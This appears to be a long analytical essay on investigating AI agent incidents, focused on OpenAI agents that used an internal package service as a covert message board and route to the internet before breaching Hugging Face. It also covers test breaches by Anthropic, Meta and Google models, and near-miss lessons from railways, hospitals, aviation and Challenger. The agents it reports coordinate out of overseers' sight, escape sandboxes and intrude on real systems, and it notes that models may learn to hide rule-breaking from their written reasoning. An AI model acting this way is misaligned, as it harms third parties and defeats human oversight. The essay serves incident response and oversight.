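Once investigators have a likely cause, they can test it by running the agent again. Ezell and colleagues call for giving them access to the same model version and runtime environment, along with details such as the temperature setting, which controls how random the model's output is. Investigators may need the developer's help, because the developer may have replaced the model since the incident. For instance, METR could not run the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

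Even with the right model, a replay may differ from the original run, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. Participants in NIST's workshop raised this as a forensic problem. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs, the chance that 50 replays will all look normal is 0.98^50, or about 36%. A company that declared the incident a one-off after 50 normal replays could easily be wrong.

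An incident is even harder to reproduce when it involves several agents. If it required ten agents to respond in a particular way, and each would do so again 90% of the time, the full sequence would recur in only about 35% of replays. This estimate assumes the agents respond independently, but often they would not, because one unusual reply can change the replies that follow. The websites they visited may also have changed, and some owners may have updated or deleted their agents.

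Investigators can reduce the variation by giving the model the recorded inputs up to a chosen point and letting it continue from there. They can then repeat the test many times with and without one suspected cause, such as a malicious post. If the agent gives away its credentials in 40 of 100 runs with the post and in none of 100 without it, the post very probably contributed. This method needs the complete context, including memory, so poor record-keeping limits what investigators can test.

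The October guidance suggests checking a repair by replaying the incident's recorded actions to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught them. This is more repeatable than having the model choose its actions again, because the recorded actions are fixed. However, it tests only the route the agent took the first time, and an agent that finds that route blocked may try another.

### People outside the platform

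An audit that covers only the platform's own systems will miss people harmed elsewhere. The agencies recommend notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if it only passed through them to reach its target. They also recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with the affected organisations' response teams. Those teams may see only a strange login, but the transcript can show what the agent was looking for and what else it touched.

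Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The criticism has some merit despite the advice on notification, because the guidance is voluntary and victims depend on an operator that may not have noticed them. Outsiders can sometimes detect a problem first, as Hugging Face did, so the agencies also tell operators to set up a channel for third parties to report incidents. An auditor could check that the channel works by sending a test report and timing the response.

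Moltbook's exposure could have affected more people than the agents' owners. The early-access list included people who might never have owned an agent on the site, and Moltbook could find them in its database. The private messages contained keys that belonged to OpenAI customers, but finding those keys would have meant searching private conversations. Agents might also have acted on posts that someone had altered. Identifying the agents that had read those posts would have required a record of which agents read what, and many websites would see no reason to keep one.

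### The operator's decisions

Wiz traced the exposure to a single database setting. An auditor would also ask why nobody had checked that setting before thousands of people started using the site. Schlicht had said publicly that he wrote none of Moltbook's code and that AI built it from his design. Using AI does not by itself explain the flaw, since a person or an automated scan could still have tested the database before launch.

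The relevant records include risk assessments, alerts and what staff did about them, changes to the software, and messages in which someone approved a launch or put off a repair. The operator holds nearly all of these. An auditor should ask who had the authority to stop the service and whether that person received the warnings. The answers may be uncomfortable for the company, so staff interviews and original messages are better evidence than a summary managers prepared for the audit.

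Ezell and colleagues' three classes leave little room for such decisions, although the aviation scheme their paper cites as a model includes poor supervision and organisational influences. An audit of a platform should add a fourth class for these decisions. Moltbook chose, or at least allowed, unlimited registration with no check on who was posting. Wiz treats this less as a flaw than as a sign of how new such platforms are, which is generous, because limits on automated registration are a familiar defence against spam. An operator should be able to explain why it went without them.

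### Before restart

Under the October guidance, operators should rebuild compromised systems from versions they have verified as clean, patch or report the flaws the agent exploited, and then test that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls all work. The Vanguard USA reports that runs should resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The operator should also record the decision and the remaining risk it accepted, so an auditor can later check what the leaders knew.

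Before declaring an exposed database fixed, an operator should list every table and try to read and change each one without permission. Moltbook needed four rounds of repairs. The first closed the most sensitive tables but left posts open to alteration, and the last covered tables that Wiz had discovered only ten minutes earlier. Repairing the worst problem first was reasonable, but if Moltbook had stopped there, strangers could have continued to feed instructions to its agents.

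Restoring a clean copy can also be hard. If Moltbook's database had been open since launch, no backup would predate the exposure. The operator could still replace every key and warn owners to check their agents' memory, but it might have to label older posts as unverified.

Incidents during training require extra care because the model may learn from them. The agencies call for recovery procedures that do not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalised every transcript in which an agent wrote about breaking a rule, the model might learn to leave any mention of rule-breaking out of its written reasoning.

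### Privacy and cost

These steps require a very large amount of data, some of it private. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants recognised a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST plans further guidance on logging but has set no deadlines. EU data-protection law also requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need, and the chance that an investigator might one day want the data is a weak justification for keeping all of it.

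An operator can store more than it discloses. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in an incident report and keeping fuller ones for investigators who ask. They would keep logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as handling money. Some business customers have agreements under which the model developer retains nothing, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. A platform that admits these customers' agents could ask the customers to keep their own logs.

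The logs can create a new hazard. Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens among the details to record, because they help establish who did what. But a log full of working tokens would be as attractive to a thief as Moltbook's open table. An operator could instead store a one-way fingerprint of each token, which lets an auditor match uses of the same token but does not grant access to anything. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an attacker might cause an incident at a competitor just so that the resulting report reveals the competitor's secrets.

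The amount of storage needed depends heavily on how the operator saves the data. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to its context, saving the entire context at every step would store about 500 million tokens, while saving only the additions would store one million. An investigator can rebuild the full context from the additions, as long as the log also records anything the harness deleted or shortened.

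Operators can also move older logs to cheaper storage. Help Net Security cites the US federal baseline, under which agencies keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. A small site like Moltbook can't realistically keep every transcript, and most are on the owners' computers anyway. It could still keep earlier versions of edited posts, record which owner registered each agent, and store its access logs where neither the agents nor anyone using the website's public key can reach them. For other records, it would need agreements with others. Participants in NIST's workshop recommended contracts that give customers audit rights and commit suppliers to preserving evidence. A platform would have to negotiate these before an incident, while its suppliers still have a reason to agree.

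## Earlier warnings that were missed or closed

Staff at OpenAI saw agents exceed their limits in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July 2026, before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Most of what outsiders know about these earlier events comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The report also includes what investigators pieced together later, but the people who made the decisions can be judged only on what staff noticed at the time.

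### What staff saw

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, many of which were meant to have no internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. In May, agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory and found a way to reach the internet through it. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board, along with instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or describe any decision the team made. The Next Web writes that the company "knew in late May" that its models were exploiting a flaw to get online. The technical report supports a weaker claim. It describes what one team saw, but not how much the team understood or whom it told.

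On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark, and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, but it is unclear whether the responders knew. Two days later, agents could run their own commands on the service, and they kept using it until their heavy activity brought it down on 4 July.

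The outage triggered an alert on 5 July, and this time responders found that agents had taken control of Artifactory. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

Rebuilding Artifactory had wiped the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not realise that the board existed or that communication between agents mattered, although the responders of 27 June had identified the board eight days earlier. The agents soon built a new one.

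The alert that finally exposed the breach came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read OpenAI's stored secrets and gained control of a machine in its cloud.

The last column of the table applies the rules OpenAI announced in August. It is partly guesswork, because the company was still deciding which behaviour belongs at which severity level.

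| Date | What staff saw, and who saw it | Decision | Stated ground | Under the later rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw message-board use and forbidden internet access | None reported | None | Escalation to safety and security staff, and probably a pause |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool and responders found agents moving through the research network | On-call staff let the run continue | None | Probably a pause, since responders had confirmed that the activity was real |
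| 5 July | Monitoring systems and responders found that agents controlled Artifactory | Staff rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July | None beyond the repairs | A response involving alignment staff, and a designated person to approve the restart |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | Responders began stopping runs that day | Activity linked to ExploitGym | A pause within about an hour, if the alert ranked as most severe |

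### Traces that nobody noticed, and a warning by e-mail

Investigators later found traces of earlier activity. On 8 May, an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open, so it tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a missing file. On 13 May, an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for that file.

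Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found in September that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way into the network, but saw no sign that they had found one. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller had flagged.

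Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the activity a "clear warning sign". It could have served as a warning if anyone at OpenAI had been looking. Because the traces stayed unread in a log, they are evidence of poor monitoring, but not that staff dismissed a warning. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it had focused them mainly on its employees' use of coding agents and paid less attention to research runs.

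Another warning did reach top executives. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees e-mailed them months before the breach, worried that the company was not monitoring new models properly during testing. According to the workers, executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible to release models on time, and the company added no security measures. The newspaper viewed the messages, but its sources are anonymous and it quotes little of the exchange. A company spokesman told the newspaper that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but acknowledged "a need to move faster".

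Unlike the other signals, the e-mails came with a stated reason for going ahead, which OpenAI's technical report never gives for its decisions. They were also the only signals that concerned a missing safeguard, so executives could have checked whether the employees were right without waiting for an agent to misbehave.

### OpenAI's verdict and its new rules

OpenAI concludes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes this conclusion with "should have" instead of "could have", which would come much closer to admitting fault.

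The company is now extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity, so an agent could keep going for an hour.

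On 27 June, the run continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff must stop a run after an unexplained alert of the highest severity unless they have evidence that it should continue. This is probably the most useful change, because a tired engineer no longer has to prove that serious harm is imminent before stopping a run.

OpenAI relies on staff to carry out the pause, and was still building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page. It was also developing tools to halt every run of a given type at once. These would have helped in July, when responders had to find and stop many separate runs.

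OpenAI also plans to make responsibility more centralised. Besides the promised rules on stopping and restarting runs, a new protocol for misaligned behaviour will name the teams that must take part in a response and set triggers for escalation. These triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which had occurred by late May. In August, OpenAI described most of these changes as things it would do, and it had not finished reviewing the decisions that preceded the breach.

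These rules are mainly about speed and authority. The published plan does not require staff to record why they closed an alert, or require anyone else to check a sample of closed alerts later. If an engineer wrongly decided after 20 minutes that an alarm was false, the run would continue and the mistake might never be discovered.

### Did the signals look decisive?

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A timeline encourages this because it lists the few alerts that turned out to matter and leaves out everything else staff were handling. Each of the early signals also had a less alarming explanation.

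In late May, agents getting online without permission could have looked like ordinary cheating. OpenAI writes that most cheating by its models consists of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. Some training tasks also allowed web access, so internet traffic was not alarming in itself. In June, the agents scanning the network were taking a hacking test. In July, responders found a compromised server and handled it as security teams normally do.

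The number of alerts is another reason to be cautious about blaming staff. OpenAI has not published how many its responders handled in June, but a later review by its competitor Anthropic gives some idea of how rare serious cases can be. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 old test runs, six of which involved a break-in at a real organisation. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless runs would have raised about 147 alerts, of which only about 4% were real. After dozens of false alarms, a reasonable person might well start to expect the next alert to be false.

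This objection is strongest for alerts that nobody had time to investigate, but responders did investigate the alert of 27 June. They correctly concluded that agents in a test were using an improvised channel to move through the company's network. They could not have known that Hugging Face would be next, but their findings were enough to show that the agents had gone beyond the limits of their task.

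Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted by IANS, goes further and argues that OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting Artifactory and that failing to add monitoring afterwards was "nothing short of negligence". His point about monitoring is strong for the restart on 7 July, since the repairs focused on closing known routes and agents found a new one within about a day. Negligence is harder to establish because it depends on what the people who approved the restart knew, and the leaders of the response apparently had not heard about the message board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell a careless judgement from a defensible one that turned out badly.

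OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying this incident, so detecting it in hindsight is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one. The alert would also have come more than a month after the internal team first saw agents online.

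### Owner, threshold and written closure

An auditor could ask whether each early signal had an owner, whether that person had a threshold for stopping the run, and whether anyone recorded why the matter was closed. The answers to these questions do not depend on what happened at Hugging Face.

Responsibility for following up warnings appears to have been unclear. One team saw the message board in May, responders identified it in June, and the leaders of the July response did not know about it. Someone assigned to follow up the first observation could have told the others. On 27 June, on-call staff "advised" that the run could continue, wording that leaves open who had the authority to decide. OpenAI's plan to clarify decision rights suggests that the company found the same problem.

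Nothing published shows that OpenAI had a threshold for this kind of behaviour before August. The company says, fairly, that what agents do may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, but a threshold can still be quite simple. IANS recommends specifying in advance which kinds of unauthorised access, scanning or credential use count as an incident, and what staff must do in response. Under such a rule, the scan of 27 June would probably have counted as an incident, whatever the agents intended.

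It is not known whether anyone recorded a reason for letting the run continue. Two sentences could have been enough, stating that the agents could reach only test machines, that an engineer had confirmed this, and that the team would check again the next morning. A reviewer could then check the claim about reachable machines without knowing how the run turned out. If the claim was well supported, the decision to continue was reasonable even though the run went badly. Closing the warning without any record would have been poor practice even if nothing had gone wrong.

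Investigators outside the company may find the answer. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Messages from 27 June would be more informative than anything staff now remember, because hindsight can affect their memories too.

### Test breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. That day it found signs that models had reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had gone unnoticed for roughly three months.

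In the tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. According to Anthropic, the instructions stated that the models had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment was used.

In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Across four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, ran on 15 real systems, and stole credentials from a security firm that had scanned it. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

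Some of the warnings were in the transcripts. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote that the system it had entered was real, then continued. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, but later concluded that it was in a simulation. Anyone who read these passages could have seen that they deserved attention. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

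Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to reach all three victims on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Three days later, Anthropic published its account and urged other developers to run similar searches. The review started because a competitor's agents had caused a public incident. Anthropic calls the review "proactive", which is true in the sense that no victim had complained.

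Much less is known about the other two companies. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) credits the news site The Information with reporting the breach first, so the disclosure was not entirely voluntary. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. WUWM (2026) reported that Meta would not say more about what the model did.

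Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran, according to a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Google had confirmed this by 29 September, when a longer version of The New York Times article listed it among the companies that had disclosed such attacks.

| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | From April 2026 | Not published | May 2026 |
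| Organisations entered | Three | One | Three |
| When the company found it | 23–24 July | Unknown, but by 5 August | Unknown, but by late September |
| How it found it | Search of 141,006 old runs | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did another firm's incident prompt a search? | Yes, OpenAI's | Unknown | Unknown |

Only Anthropic's case therefore clearly shows one company's incident exposing another's. Irregular opened its own investigation after Anthropic contacted it, and it may have found the problems at its other customers. This would fit the dates, but it is a guess. The three cases are also not independent examples of companies running unsafe tests, because the companies shared a contractor, and similar faults in its environments may account for much of what happened.

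Outsiders found some of OpenAI's remaining cases. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI staff learned of their agents' role in the RubyGems incident, which involved a public software repository, only after the Nightingale Collective had discovered it. Searching old records evidently does not find every case, even when a company knows what to look for.

These cases show that serious breaches can sit in a developer's records for months without anyone acting on them, but they cannot show how often this happens. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two in nine days did not amount to an industry pattern. The later cases have the same limitation, since every case comes from a company that eventually disclosed it. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 give a rate of break-ins for one company's tests. To calculate a rate of missed reviews,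 a researcher would need to know how many alerts and suspicious transcripts each company had, how many of those its staff reviewed, and what they decided, including at companies that have never announced a breach.

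## What a near miss shows, and why it is often misread

The alerts at OpenAI and the unread transcripts at Anthropic mattered only if a review could have prevented something worse. The usual case for reviewing near misses is that they have the same causes as accidents, that a review can find those causes, and that the organisation will then change something. If any of these claims is false, staff would do better to spend the time elsewhere. The evidence for shared causes is fairly good, but the evidence that organisations learn and act is much weaker.

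### Heinrich's ratio and the railway studies

The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) he estimated that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. If all 330 have the same causes, a company can learn from the 300 harmless events instead of waiting for a major injury.

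Later researchers could not check the ratio because nobody could find Heinrich's original records. A single ratio is also implausible across different hazards, since office workers get thousands of paper cuts for each serious injury, while few people who fall off a crane escape serious injury. Taking the ratio too literally can be dangerous. Before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had treated improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe, even though preventing trips and cuts does little to prevent explosions.

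The argument for reviewing near misses depends on a particular kind of near miss having similar causes to the corresponding accident, whether there are 300 near misses per accident or three. Safety researchers call this the common cause hypothesis. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) describes it as the idea that similar networks of factors influence both kinds of event.

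Wright and van der Schaaf (2005) acknowledge in *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* that the hypothesis is controversial. One reason is that earlier studies often confused it with the ratio. In their own test, published in 2004, they sorted causes from British railway data into 21 types and compared how often each type appeared in events that led to death or injury, events that led to damage, and near misses. The proportions differed significantly for only three types. This is a small discrepancy, since about one of 21 comparisons would differ by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, found the same pattern of causes in Dutch accidents and near misses in which trains had passed a stop signal.

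This is reasonable evidence that the hypothesis holds for railways. But a study can also find few differences because it has too few events to detect them, and similar causes do not prove that fixing the causes of near misses prevents accidents.

A near miss also differs from an accident in that something stopped the harm. In the UK AI Security Institute's July runs, a volunteer maintainer refused an agent's malicious code. Reviewers should ask why the agent wrote the code and whether another maintainer would have refused it.

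### What hospitals copied from aviation

Hospitals have tested the claims about learning and action. From about 2000, health services set up reporting systems modelled on aviation's, and staff have since submitted millions of reports. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) argues that health services copied the wrong part of aviation's approach.

In an airline, a report is a brief and often ambiguous prompt for an investigation. The standard example is a defective orange wire in one aircraft, which leads to checks on that type of aircraft throughout the industry. This works because airlines, manufacturers and regulators already have people whose job is to investigate and then get something changed. Health services built the forms and databases without an equivalent network of investigators. Macrae sums up the result as "we collect too much and do too little", and compares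 it to the 47 filing cabinets of old investigations that British Airways had in 1989, most of only historical interest.

Patient falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the English and Welsh national system. With so many already recorded, another report of an ordinary fall probably taught nobody anything. Macrae points out that repeated reports of the same event suggest an organisation that reports incidents well but learns little from them. A drop in reports is also hard to interpret, because staff may have fixed the problem or just grown used to it.

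Macrae proposes that organisations ask for reports of specific kinds of event, including near misses, and revise the list as they learn more. A general category would catch anything the list missed. Reports would go to an independent safety team, because a line manager may filter out bad news. Managers would have to account for what they improved after an investigation.

*The problem with incident reporting* is an argument based on other people's studies, and Macrae has worked as a consultant on patient safety. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply from a research group that had analysed more than 50,000 primary care reports, argues that the reports have more value, but agrees that simply collecting more of them is not the answer. The two positions are compatible, since a pattern in thousands of reports can show investigators where to look, but someone still has to investigate.

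In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2016) criticise another practice that hospitals borrowed from high-risk industries. Its name encourages investigators to look for a single cause when there are usually several, and many investigations end in weak remedies such as reminders and retraining. After about 15 years of incident reporting in healthcare, there was still little evidence that it had made care safer. Aviation has a much better safety record, but it also improved its aircraft, training and warning systems, so reporting alone does not explain the difference.

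### The close calls near Reagan National Airport

American aviation has failed to act on near misses too. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) sets out the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which Homendy chairs. The helicopter in the collision was following a charted route along the Potomac River that crossed beneath the approach to a runway. A helicopter over the eastern shoreline at the recommended maximum of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a landing aircraft, and the gap was smaller farther out over the river. Controllers relied heavily on pilots to see one another and keep apart.

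Several sets of records showed the danger. The figures for the closest encounters come from the board's March 2025 count, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

| Record | Period | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Data on aircraft positions | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft, about 390 a month |
| The closest of those encounters | The same | 85 with less than 1,500 feet between them horizontally and 200 feet vertically |
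| Radar data on two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet |
| Voluntary reports from airline pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls (the match with the other 85 is a coincidence) |
| Automated reports of possible risks | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874, none of which reviewers classed as a near midair collision |

The 874 automated reports are the most troubling because people at the FAA did review them. According to Homendy, the reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and they differed on what counted as a possible collision. If the rules allow a helicopter to pass 75 feet below an airliner, a reviewer who checks only for violations will find nothing wrong.

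A group of tower controllers did much better with a single event, a 2013 near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area. Their working group proposed moving or closing that section of the route, and repeated the proposal in later years. The controllers knew the airspace and correctly identified the hazard from one near miss, which supports the claims about shared causes and the value of review.

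The FAA failed to act on what the group found. Members could not recall senior managers explaining why they had not adopted the proposal. When the group asked for warnings about "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, the FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground. The agency could not produce any record of the annual route reviews that its rules required. Six weeks after the collision, it removed the section of route from the charts.

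NTSB investigators listed both the lack of regular review and the failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. Congress has also been slow to act. The board had recommended for decades that civilian aircraft carry equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic, but lawmakers agreed to require it only in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*.

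It was easier to act on the information when it reached someone who could use it directly. For example, helicopter operators mostly did not know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures once it found out.

Until 2023, the tower's supervisors had to log when and why they gave one controller responsibility for both helicopters and airliners. The board concluded that dropping this requirement made supervisors less likely to think about the risk. On the night of the collision, one controller was doing both jobs, although enough staff were available to split the work.

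Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators made several of these counts only after the collision, when they knew what to look for, and the 85 closest encounters amounted to about one in 11,000 commercial operations. The FAA would have needed the same count for other airports to judge how serious that rate was. The board has recommended a standard definition of a close encounter and a public database, which would make that comparison possible. But hindsight does not excuse how the controllers' proposals were handled, because the controllers had identified the place and the remedy years before the collision.

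### What ten harmless crossings prove

The number of close encounters that end without a collision, and how alike they are, determine how reassuring the record is. Before January 2025 there had been thousands, and it was tempting to conclude that the arrangement worked.

AI testing provides a smaller example. In 10 of the UK AI Security Institute's July runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. Suppose each of those runs counts as one crossing of a boundary, and that every crossing has the same probability *p* of causing harm. If the crossings are independent, the probability that all ten end harmlessly is (1 − *p*)^10. To find the highest harm rate that is compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set that probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

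(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If 26% of crossings caused harm, ten in a row would still end harmlessly one time in 20. Ten harmless crossings therefore rule out harm rates above about 26%, but not a rate of 10% or 20%. The 26% is only an upper limit, so the true rate could also be close to zero. This limit falls slowly as harmless crossings accumulate, from 95% after one to about 10% after 30 and about 1% after 300.

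This ceiling assumes the ten July runs were independent, but nine involved the same model, and some agents built on an earlier agent's work. If the ten runs contained only as much information as three independent ones, the ceiling would be 63%. The crossings also differed in kind, and an agent that sends a stranger an odd message does not have the same chance of causing harm as one that tries to slip malicious code into widely used software. Other evidence may justify a lower estimate, for example if maintainers nearly always refuse such code, but the absence of harm in these runs is not enough to justify one.

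The airport's record was far longer but still did not rule out a serious risk of collision. Applying the same formula to 15,214 encounters without a collision gives an upper limit of about one collision per 5,100 encounters. At 390 encounters a month, that is one every 13 months.

A near miss is also evidence of how often the dangerous situation arises. The risk in any run is the chance that an agent crosses the boundary multiplied by the chance that a crossing causes harm. Suppose a team expects one crossing in 1,000 runs and thinks half of all crossings cause harm, which makes the risk 0.05% per run. It then sees ten crossings in 122 runs, all harmless. If it now puts the chance of a crossing at 8% and, generously, cuts the chance of harm per crossing to 5%, its estimate of the risk should rise to 0.4% per run, eight times what it was before. If the team looked only at the lack of harm,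 it would conclude that the agents were safer than it had thought.

### "It held" and "it almost happened"

People often read a harmless outcome as a sign of safety when it was due to luck, even when they have the relevant facts. This mistake is called near-miss discounting. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, proposed that people treat near misses as successes and so feel safer afterwards.

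In one experiment, students, NASA employees and contractors judged a manager in charge of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same questionable decisions, but depending on the version, the mission succeeded, failed, or had a problem that only good luck kept from ruining it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. Since the decisions were the same in all three versions, the differences in ratings mostly reflected luck.

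Another experiment tested how people act after a near miss. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. They could all consult estimates of wheel damage, but the researchers told only one group that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. When a severe sandstorm was likely, three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others, according to the researchers' later summary.

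Some difference between the groups is reasonable, because surviving a storm is weak evidence that storms are less dangerous than estimated. But if each storm has a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, a rover will still survive three in a row about 22% of the time. Dillon and Tinsley argue that near misses lower the risk people feel even when the statistical risk has not changed.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with decisions about a house in a hurricane's path, a cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur made riskier choices afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. In an article on PreventionWeb,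 the researchers call the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable", and note that nearly every near miss can be read either way.

The maintainer's refusal in July is a good example. A manager could truthfully write that the open-source project's review process worked, or that only a volunteer's judgement kept an AI agent's malicious code out of other people's software. The second account gives colleagues a much better reason to change the test.

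A near miss can be evidence that a safeguard works. If a well-tested monitor stops an agent, as it has stopped hundreds of others, some confidence in the monitor is justified. Tinsley and her colleagues studied "chance-dependent good outcomes" and excluded events in which last-minute heroic efforts averted the crisis. Reviewers should therefore identify what prevented the harm and consider how often it would work again.

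These experiments mostly concern individuals making decisions on paper, where a mistake has few consequences. Organisations have procedures, specialists and time to argue, which may reduce the effect or may only give it official approval. A study of flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010 comes closer to real decisions. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, NASA was more likely to recognise near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. But leaders may stress safety after an accident, when everyone is more alert anyway, so their emphasis may not explain all of the difference.

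### How damaged seals became acceptable

Repeated near misses can change what an organisation regards as normal. At Reagan National, controllers assumed that helicopter crews who offered to stay clear of an aircraft had already seen it, but one Army instructor admitted that he sometimes made the offer before he had. Homendy calls this kind of drift "normalization of deviance", a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

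The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found damage to a ring. They concluded from tests that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint, and there was a second ring as a backup. They accepted the damage as a tolerable risk, and flights continued.

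Later flights had worse damage, and in some cases gas got past the first ring. Each time, engineers found an explanation and widened the limits of what they would accept. Each safe return seemed to confirm their analysis. The night before the last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

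Vaughan argues that people at NASA largely followed the safety rules, and that the damage came to seem normal through the official process. This contradicts the common explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. It also suggests that more reviews are not enough, because NASA did review its near misses. The reviewers compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted, even though the original design allowed for none.

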